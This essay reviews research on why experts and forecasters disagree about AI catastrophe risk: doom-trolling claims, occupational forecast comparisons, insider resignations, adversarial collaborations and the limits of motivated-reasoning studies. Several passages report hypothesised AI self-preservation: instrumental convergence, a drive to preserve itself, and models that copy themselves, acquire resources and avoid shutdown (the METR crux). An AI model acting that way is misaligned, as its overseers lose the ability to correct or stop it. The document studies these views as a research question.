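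Critics also accuse AI companies of profiting from fear. According to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, coined the term "doom trolling" for companies that issue grave warnings about their own products "while acting helpless to do anything about it". The article also quotes Matt Aubin, a technology investigator, and Chongwei Chen, who runs the software firm DataNumen. Aubin said that fear makes a chatbot feel as important as its creators want it to, and that people may trust only a few large companies to build AI if it threatens civilisation. Chen reported hearing executives call their own safety posts "investor catnip". Chen has a stake too, since rules that only the largest companies could follow would hurt smaller ones.

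The counterargument is that such warnings are a risky way to advertise, because a company that calls its products dangerous makes it easier for governments to restrict them. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company that has often warned about the technology. Those warnings may have made the order easier to justify, whether or not they caused it. Writers such as Yudkowsky were also predicting extinction long before companies sold chatbots.

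Like compensatory control, the two accusations against developers would together fit any outcome, because a company could be faulted for either reassurance or alarm. The doom-trolling charge can be tested on its own. If the warnings are mostly marketing, employees should be less worried in private than their companies sound in public. Companies should also emphasize spectacular future dangers and play down present ones that could get them sued.

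Critics of AI hype have something to gain too. A professor who calls extinction warnings nonsense may get a newspaper column out of it, and researchers in other fields may resent the money going to AI. But alarm probably attracts more attention than doubt, so someone who only wanted an audience might do better by warning of disaster. Technology companies have also exaggerated so often that remembering their past claims could be enough to make someone sceptical.

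### Comparing forecasts by occupation

Anyone can think of a motive for any estimate, so it is more useful to check whether people in different jobs give different answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, using the first three waves of LEAP, which began in June 2025. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on policy. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of these groups on each question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress than another.

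Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This gives little support to the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress while industry staff expect it to be fast. The experts still disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Both groups included people from all four fields.

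Murphy and colleagues warn that comparisons between such small groups can easily miss real differences. This is a problem for any single comparison, but less so for all 408 together. If two groups of 76 really differed by 0.3 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.15 between occupation and forecast), and everyone answered, a little under half of such comparisons would reach significance. Fewer than one in twelve did, so most of the differences must be smaller than that. There could still be larger differences on a few questions that the comparisons missed.

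The groups are also broad. Only 20 of the 76 people in industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so most of them had less at stake than an employee of a leading AI company. These questions were about progress rather than danger. The institute's summary of the ninth wave, which did ask about catastrophe, doesn't divide the experts by occupation.

Superforecasters are a useful comparison because few of them earn their living from AI. Murphy and colleagues could not distinguish superforecasters' forecasts from experts' on 69% of the questions about progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were large. The median expert thought driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to account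 for 45% of new drug sales in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

Experts have so far underestimated AI progress. If they expected more progress because their careers depend on it, they should tend to overestimate it. In a 2022 survey that Murphy and colleagues cite, a small group of experts expected faster progress than about 80 superforecasters did, and both groups underestimated what AI could do by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a later survey, from November and December 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

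Having no stake in AI doesn't seem to make people less worried about it either. In the ninth wave, superforecasters thought a major harm event caused by AI was slightly more likely than experts did.

The heads of the leading AI companies differ from the panel much more than the panel's occupational groups differ from each other. They predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, while most of the panel expected it later. The executives have far more money at stake than their employees, but they also see unreleased models, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to start an AI company.

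It can be a mistake to discount what AI executives say because of their interests. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said the company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A few of the LEAP experts who thought a solution unlikely dismissed the claim as corporate talk. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. The executives' general view of how fast AI would advance in mathematics was closer to the truth than that of the experts who dismissed the claim, although the proof doesn't show that DeepMind was right about its own work.

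Experts at universities and private companies differ more clearly in how much they trust companies with AI. Between August and October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. If the two groups were the same size, this gap would equal a correlation of about 0.21, which is stronger than the average link between neuroticism and attitudes to AI.

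The industry experts were partly judging their own employers, so loyalty or self-interest could have made them more generous. They may also have known about precautions that outsiders couldn't see. Distrust of companies may have kept some experts at universities. The answers are more than two years old, and they don't show what probability either group would give to a catastrophe.

### Toxicologists and drug trials

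Researchers who study other risks have looked at professional stakes for longer. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and the general public about the dangers of chemicals. Toxicologists in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, although they all had access to the same journals.

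The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict what a chemical will do to people. Experts have more room to lean towards the answer that suits them when their science depends on an uncertain inference like that. AI researchers have to make a similar inference when they use tests on today's models to predict how a much more capable one would behave.

LEAP may have found so little difference between occupations for two reasons. Industry toxicologists' employers had a fairly simple interest in chemicals looking safe, whereas an AI company might gain from either reassurance or alarm. LEAP's forecasters also expect someone to check their answers against events, and a biased forecast of driverless taxi trips in 2030 will eventually turn out wrong. Nobody was going to score the toxicologists' opinions about chemicals in general. Pew's question about trusting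 companies is more like the toxicology survey in both respects, and it produced a similar gap. A fair comparison of p(doom) by occupation might also find one, because forecasters don't expect anyone to score that answer soon.

In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined studies that had compared published drug and device research funded by manufacturers with research funded in other ways. The manufacturer-funded research reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. For example, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 67% of the manufacturer-funded studies would.

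The sponsored studies weren't obviously worse by the usual standards of trial design. Companies may have compared their products with weak treatments or left disappointing results unpublished. They may also have paid mainly for trials of products that were likely to work, which would be a selection effect. But that selection wouldn't explain why the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less well than other studies' conclusions did.

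Money could affect AI forecasts in similar ways even if every forecaster answers honestly. Funders decide which questions researchers ask and which dangers get years of study. LEAP received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded much of the work on AI risk. Even so, Murphy and colleagues reported that most of the panel's predictions fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. This one result doesn't show that funding has no influence. In medicine, researchers had to compare a great many studies to detect the influence of funding.

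### Does the job change the mind?

Like the toxicology survey, every comparison of occupations above used answers people gave only after they had chosen their jobs, so any difference could be a selection effect.

Researchers could test whether jobs change people's estimates by following them over time, as they could with membership of a community. They could ask applicants to AI companies and safety organisations for their p(doom) before they hear whether they have the job, and again a year later. Applicants who narrowly missed out would show how much the estimates of similar people changed anyway. If the average estimate fell from 12% to 8% among those who joined a company, but from 12% to 11% among those who narrowly missed out, the job would account for about three points of the four-point fall.

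It would still be unclear whether those three points came from money or knowledge, because a new employee also sees how the company tests its models. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing engineers who do the same work but joined a few months apart, before and after a jump in the company's valuation. One may hold shares worth several times as much as the other's. If money shifts beliefs, that engineer's p(doom) should have fallen further since joining. Researchers could also compare employees' answers before and after Anthropic's recent stock market listing, which allowed outsiders to buy the company's shares and put a daily price on what its staff own. They would need answers from before the listing, and would have to allow for everything else that happened to AI at the time.

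The same design would work for pessimists. A safety researcher whose salary depends on renewing a grant has more to lose if the danger turns out to be small than one with a permanent university post. If financial stakes affect estimates, the grant-funded researcher should be slower to lower an estimate after reassuring news.

These studies should ask about more than p(doom), because people can reconcile a high estimate with a job at an AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, believed that colleagues saw the hazards clearly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their reason for carrying on as the belief that a competitor would move faster if they stopped. That belief may be correct, but it is also convenient for someone who wants to keep working at an AI company. Coxon described what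 sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead. Motivated reasoning could therefore change only what employees think would happen if their company stopped, and a survey that compared p(doom) alone would miss this effect.

### Speaking against one's own interest

People usually give more weight to a claim when the speaker stands to lose by making it. For example, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon told the news site Axios he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. Others had resigned from AI companies over safety, but after years of work and presumably with their shares. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing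 stunt."

The sacrifice makes it hard to argue that Coxon was promoting Anthropic for money. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might in theory have gained if his warning had hurt only Anthropic. But when he resigned, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and a general loss of confidence in AI would have reduced the value of his remaining shares.

Leaving can also bring status. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million, and few 27-year-old researchers reach that many people by staying in their jobs. Coxon can't have counted on so many readers, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether. Still, a person who resigns in protest can expect admiration from those who already agree, and perhaps later invitations to speak or write. This gain in reputation may offset some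 of the financial loss.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and kept his job. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Saying this in public goes against one of Hubinger's interests, because it is awkward for his employer, but serves another, because a high risk makes his field more important.

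*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, provides the most recent evidence. It draws on over two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who got no public credit for speaking. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made public safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

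This counts against the simplest version of the doom-trolling charge, which implies that staff are calmer in private than their employers are in public. The sources gained no fame, and a company that can't release its best product loses revenue, so employees with shares were mostly speaking against their financial interest. Although stories about models too powerful to release could impress investors, complaints that executives are out of touch are poor advertising.

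The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Such promises are easy to make before a company has to keep them, but Anthropic also said it had already accepted delays in training a recent model to improve security.

But neither the resignation nor the anonymous interviews show what a typical employee thinks. If one employee in a thousand would resign in alarm even when the danger was negligible, two companies with 10,000 staff between them would produce ten such resignations, and reporters would hear from those ten far more often than from the rest. Two dozen worried sources would also be a tiny fraction of the staff, though the view they described may be much more common. An anonymous survey of everyone at both companies about equity and p(doom) would be far more informative.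 It could also show whether the people who spoke to Axios had more or less to lose than their colleagues.

Sceptics sometimes speak against their financial interests too. In *I'm just stuck*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, who worked at OpenAI for eight months and left after deciding that AI companies were tremendously overvalued. Ho still held about $700,000 of equity in the company, so he stood to benefit if other people disagreed with him. His example supports doubts about what AI companies are worth, but that is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous, since an overvalued company could still build something that causes a catastrophe.

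A sacrifice mainly shows sincerity. Coxon and Ho probably both mean what they say, and each had inside knowledge that most commentators lack. But either could still be wrong, and people who give up money for a belief may then find it harder to abandon, because they would have to admit they gave up the money for nothing.

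## How much of the disagreement do arguments explain?

Coxon and Ho could both explain why they left, and most people with a firm view about AI can give reasons for it. Perhaps these reasons determine their views, and optimists and pessimists differ because they accept different premises or know different arguments, while their temperaments, friends and salaries explain little. If so, people who know the arguments should think differently from people who don't, and exchanging arguments should bring the two sides closer.

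### A tool or an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, probably in the summer of 2024, which claims about advanced AI they accepted. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety.

Their answers formed two overlapping clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would be hard to control and tended to expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Of all the experts, 77% agreed that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

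Someone who thinks the off switch will always work has little reason to fear AI, but that doesn't explain why they think so. Field suspects that many sceptics haven't read the research on AI safety. Only 21% of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew the term better tended to disagree more that the risks were overstated (a correlation of −0.23). That is about twice the size of the average correlation between neuroticism and attitudes to AI, but it accounts for only 5% of the variance. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40.

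Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers learn these terms for their work, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, with an average agreement of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics. On Field's figures, being a safety researcher correlated with rejecting the claim at about 0.42. If it also correlated with knowing the term at 0.5, the ten or so safety researchers alone could produce a correlation of 0.21 between knowing the term and rejecting the claim, which is nearly as large as the one Field found. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

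Field also tested the effect of arguments by randomly assigning each expert a short passage to read. The passage was either a warning about AI or another technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 experts reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

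Some readers understood the argument and rejected it. One objected to extending past trends into the future, saying that by the same logic, computer chips would keep shrinking until their transistors were smaller than physics allows. Reading more about AI safety probably would not have changed that person's mind.

### Which premises divide the two sides

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the disputed premises in the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with many guests from science and technology. The latest version (September 2026) covers 493 episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026.

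Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated, and to sort the premises into five types. The researchers then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different guest, and found 7,526 pairs whose conclusions conflicted. For each of these pairs, they looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the two guests settled all the others.

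| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional (what a term means) | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Guests stated many facts but rarely disagreed about them. Forecasts made up a tenth of their premises but a quarter of their root disagreements.

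The disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, and that people's AI assistants will block attempts to manipulate their users, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence safe permanently would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug, and that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover when those measures fail.

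This fits the view that premises explain the disagreement, and it makes a clash of values an unlikely explanation. The method can detect such a clash, since values accounted for a third of the guests' disagreements about AI companions. But Koçak and colleagues analyse what people said in public and make no claim about why they said it. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, someone who wants to believe a conclusion builds a case for it that would satisfy a neutral observer. A guest who was optimistic because they owned shares in an AI company would therefore be unlikely to give the shares as a reason. Their case would consist largely of causal claims and forecasts about AI, because those are the hardest to check.

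### Four months of discussion

If people disagree because of their premises, discussing those premises should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity in four stages. They had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other.

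The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They differed much less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI reached that standard in 2025. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

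Critics thought the tournament was a poor test. AI was only one of many subjects, participants wrote fewer comments as the months passed, and some of the AI experts may have known little about extinction risk. Many superforecasters had hardly encountered the arguments before.

### Eight weeks with the other side

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second study that the institute designed to meet these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and it ran through April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by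 staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study.

Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might be so important and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case would persuade the concerned group.

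The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but most people survived would not count.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group moved much further in percentage points, but both groups moved only a little in odds, which Bayes' rule uses. The sceptics' odds rose by about a fifth, and the concerned group's fell by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end.

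Even this change owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one gave a reason closer to an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

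Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement, one of which was that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments. This looks unlikely, because each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. Most participants were also satisfied with the opposing group, though three of the concerned participants were not. But summarising an argument is easier than appreciating why it persuades people, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

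Another possibility was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts about the most promising. The best crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

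For a typical pair from opposite groups, learning whether METR had found the abilities would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Beforehand, the sceptic gave a 0.20% chance of catastrophe and the concerned participant 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, the sceptic would go to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which would widen the gap. If it didn't, the concerned participant would drop to 19.4% and the sceptic would hardly move. Both thought METR was more likely not to find them, so on average they expected to end up about one percentage point closer.

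Part of the reason is mathematical. A forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.10% would therefore contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10% chance of rising to 1% or above. A low estimate limits how much a forecaster can expect to move, whatever their motives.

Many popular topics were not cruxes. Learning whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require tests of AI systems, would not have changed the median estimate in either group. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, but said that such a success would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.12%. By their own account, AI's recent successes in mathematics should have had little effect on these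 sceptics.

Changes in their own peers' views would matter more to both groups. The most informative question for sceptics was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs.

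This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is more likely. If people whose reasoning you respect change their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. Each group mainly trusted people like themselves.

### The same danger at different speeds

The groups also disagreed about the more distant future, mainly over timing. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that many important tasks might still need humans, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might decide not to use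 powerful AI widely.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of disasters caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. The median probability that at least one would happen was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. Sceptics put 7.6% on the years before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the rest of the period, while the concerned group put 35%, 3% and 1% on the same periods.

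A p(doom) that covers only this century can therefore make a disagreement about speed look like one about whether AI is dangerous. Several sceptics considered their own estimates alarmingly high, and one called even a 1% risk "a high risk". But nobody can accurately forecast a thousand years ahead, and the two groups' estimates for that period may have been closer partly because both groups were guessing.

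The remaining explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

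Temperament could have contributed to these differences. The sceptics spent more time on each question and met deadlines more often than the concerned group, so Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report suspected that the concerned group was more open to experience. The report includes no personality scores to test either idea. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who may earn that title partly through diligence, so conscientiousness could explain why they were in the study without explaining their low estimates.

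The study had only 22 participants, and their estimates are more than three years old. Superforecasters may have become more worried since then, judging by their answers about major harm from AI in LEAP's ninth wave. But such harm could fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

### Audiences that did change their minds

Other people have changed their views after much less discussion. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about AI's present harms. Because a headline contains hardly any argument, these experiments show that exposure to a claim can raise concern, but not that people weighed the reasons for it.

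At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions. Among the 89 people who answered both questionnaires, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of them, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

People who already knew the subject changed their answers less. The average rise was 12 percentage points among those who had heard a little about the arguments, 10 among those who had heard a moderate amount and three among those who had heard a great deal. The average among self-described experts fell by four points, though only two of the ten changed their answers. One would expect this pattern if people were responding to arguments, because those who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But people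 who have thought about a subject for years may also be more attached to their views.

Newcomers' confidence rose the most too, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. But a persuasive speaker can make an audience more confident whether or not the argument is sound. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the average rise is too high.

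After the talk, people who had known less about the subject gave higher estimates (a correlation of −0.25). In Field's survey, by contrast, the experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned. So whether learning about AI risk makes people more or less worried depends on what they hear and on who chose to listen.

A selection effect could explain much of the contrast between the Harvard audience and the adversarial collaboration. The institute picked its sceptics from people who had just spent months in a tournament about existential risk and still put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. This group was unlikely to include anyone whom the standard arguments could easily persuade. Members of the concerned group had probably heard the usual objections many times. The collaboration shows that further discussion does little to persuade people like these, but it leaves open how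 many others had already changed their minds.

Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument may still have held the original belief because it met a psychological need. Psychologists often say that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet such needs. But *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites work in which a conversation with an AI, using evidence tailored to the person's own theory, substantially weakened the belief, and the effect lasted.

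### Why honest forecasters might stay apart

The differences in worldview that Rosenberg and colleagues describe could keep two groups disagreeing after eight weeks of discussion, even if everyone involved wanted only the truth. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possibility, but such a small change in views doesn't prove it.

One concerned participant said that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group lists the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic thinks that five things must all go wrong, and gives each a 30% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Suppose a concerned forecaster thinks that three things must all go right, and gives each a 90% chance on the same basis. The probability of survival is then 0.9³, or about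 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. The inputs are invented, but the resulting extinction probabilities are not far from the two groups' actual medians. Each step looks moderate, so discussing the steps one at a time might never reveal why the totals differ a hundredfold.

Distrust of long arguments has a similar effect. Suppose a sceptic believes that clever people can produce a persuasive theoretical case for almost anything, and so thinks such a case is only 1.2 times as likely to exist if the danger is real as if it isn't. Hearing the case should then raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%, the same change as in the sceptics' median. To reach the concerned group's final 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 250 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who trusts theoretical arguments more could reasonably think the same case provides much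 of that evidence.

Participants also disagreed about what the same event would mean, and not always along group lines. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their estimates of the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall and four said it would stay the same. Some thought such growth would suggest that people could control powerful AI, and others that dangerous AI was close. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lower risk. If people had interpreted the event only to defend their side's position, the members of each group should have agreed with one another more.

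A wish, temperament or professional training could still affect which list a person starts with or how much they distrust theory. Researchers could learn more by giving the same people equally long theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects. If the sceptics were just as doubtful about those, their low estimates would look like part of a general way of reasoning. The case for a motive would be stronger if they readily accepted long arguments about everything except AI. Researchers should also give the concerned group this test and include some arguments with reassuring conclusions about AI.

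## Can the studies tell motivated reasoning from honest disagreement?

Most experiments on motivated reasoning only check whether people judge evidence more kindly when they like its conclusion. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that the two usual ways of doing this often can't show that a motive was responsible. Some researchers describe the same methods to everyone but vary which political side the result suits. Others keep the information the same and vary which party's politicians endorse it. Both changes affect not only what people want to believe but also how well the information fits what they already think and how far they trust its source.

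*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, gives an example from Kahan's work. Participants took a short reasoning test and then heard either that people who accept climate change do better on it or that sceptics do. Each side considered the test more valid when told that its own members did better. But an environmentalist who has met many careless sceptics has an honest reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do better.

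The same problem arises with AI. Suppose a programmer and a lawyer both put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, and the company that built it reports that it passed its safety tests. The programmer thinks a pass is four times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, so the programmer's odds of danger fall from 1:9 to 1:36, or about 2.7%. The lawyer thinks the company would report a pass either way, so the lawyer's estimate stays at 10%. Neither wants a particular answer, but the programmer could accuse the lawyer of ignoring good news, and the lawyer could call the programmer gullible.

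They might have given the same answers if they did have motives. A programmer with shares in the company could have settled on a ratio of four because it was comforting. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain why an observer can't tell the difference. A person's beliefs before and after a piece of news show how strong they took the evidence to be, but not how strong it was. Here the right ratio depends on how often dangerous models pass this company's tests, which nobody knows.

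People can even start with the same opinion of a test and rationally end up with different ones. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a pessimist thinks there is a 90% chance. Both think the company's tests are equally likely to be sound, always giving the right verdict, or worthless, passing every model. When the model passes, the optimist should still think there is a 47% chance that the tests are sound. The pessimist should drop to 9%, because a dangerous model could only have passed worthless tests. A psychologist who asked them to rate the tests would find a large gap in the direction that bias predicts, although both had reasoned correctly. Both should also lower their estimates of the chance that the model is dangerous, the optimist to about 5% and the pessimist to about 82%.

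It is therefore better to ask people what they believe after seeing the evidence than how good they think it is. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study in which Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than other people did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Someone who calls a paper on AI risk weak may likewise raise their p(doom) after reading it.

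### Correlations without an effect of temperament

In an experiment, researchers can at least control what each participant sees. The surveys that link neuroticism to less favourable views of AI have no such control, so their small correlations could arise even if temperament had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

Believing in doom may make people anxious. Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician, described a recent survey of 80 people who work on AI safety, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. In the survey, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 54% reported anxiety or worry, 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 22% reported a fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back on their work or leaving it. People under strain may have been more willing to answer, and the published figures don't separate AI safety from the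 other causes.

The work may also be stressful for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% said they had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many people in AI safety have a similar working life, moving between short fellowships and grants with no prospect of a permanent post.

Even a modest effect of belief on mood could explain the published correlations. Suppose temperament has no influence on what people expect from AI, but one person in ten becomes convinced that catastrophe is likely, and this conviction raises their neuroticism scores by half a standard deviation. A survey of the whole population would then show a correlation of about 0.15 between neuroticism and pessimism, slightly more than the average of 0.12 in the studies of attitudes to AI.

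Only long-term data could show which came first, and no study seems to have followed AI safety workers from before they entered the field. Such a study would also have to track people who left. If the most distressed people quit, data from only those who remain would make the work seem less distressing than it is on average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed a group of AI researchers who had answered an earlier survey, but it tracked their forecasts rather than their moods.

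Neuroticism and pessimism about AI may also share causes, such as age, sex and education. Women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism, and in many polls they are warier of AI. If being a woman correlated at 0.2 with each, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.04 between the two (0.2 × 0.2), a third of the average correlation in the published studies. Researchers can adjust for sex and age fairly safely, but adjusting for education is riskier. If anxiety leads some people to leave school early, and less schooling makes them warier of AI, adjusting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

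Some people agree with almost any statement on a questionnaire, so they agree both that they get nervous easily and that AI worries them. If this habit accounts for 10% of the variance in each score, it produces a correlation of 0.10 by itself. Including statements with the opposite meaning reduces the problem, and so does asking the questions about temperament and AI months apart. Having a friend or relative rate the person's temperament would be better still, because the same person's answering habits couldn't then affect both scores.

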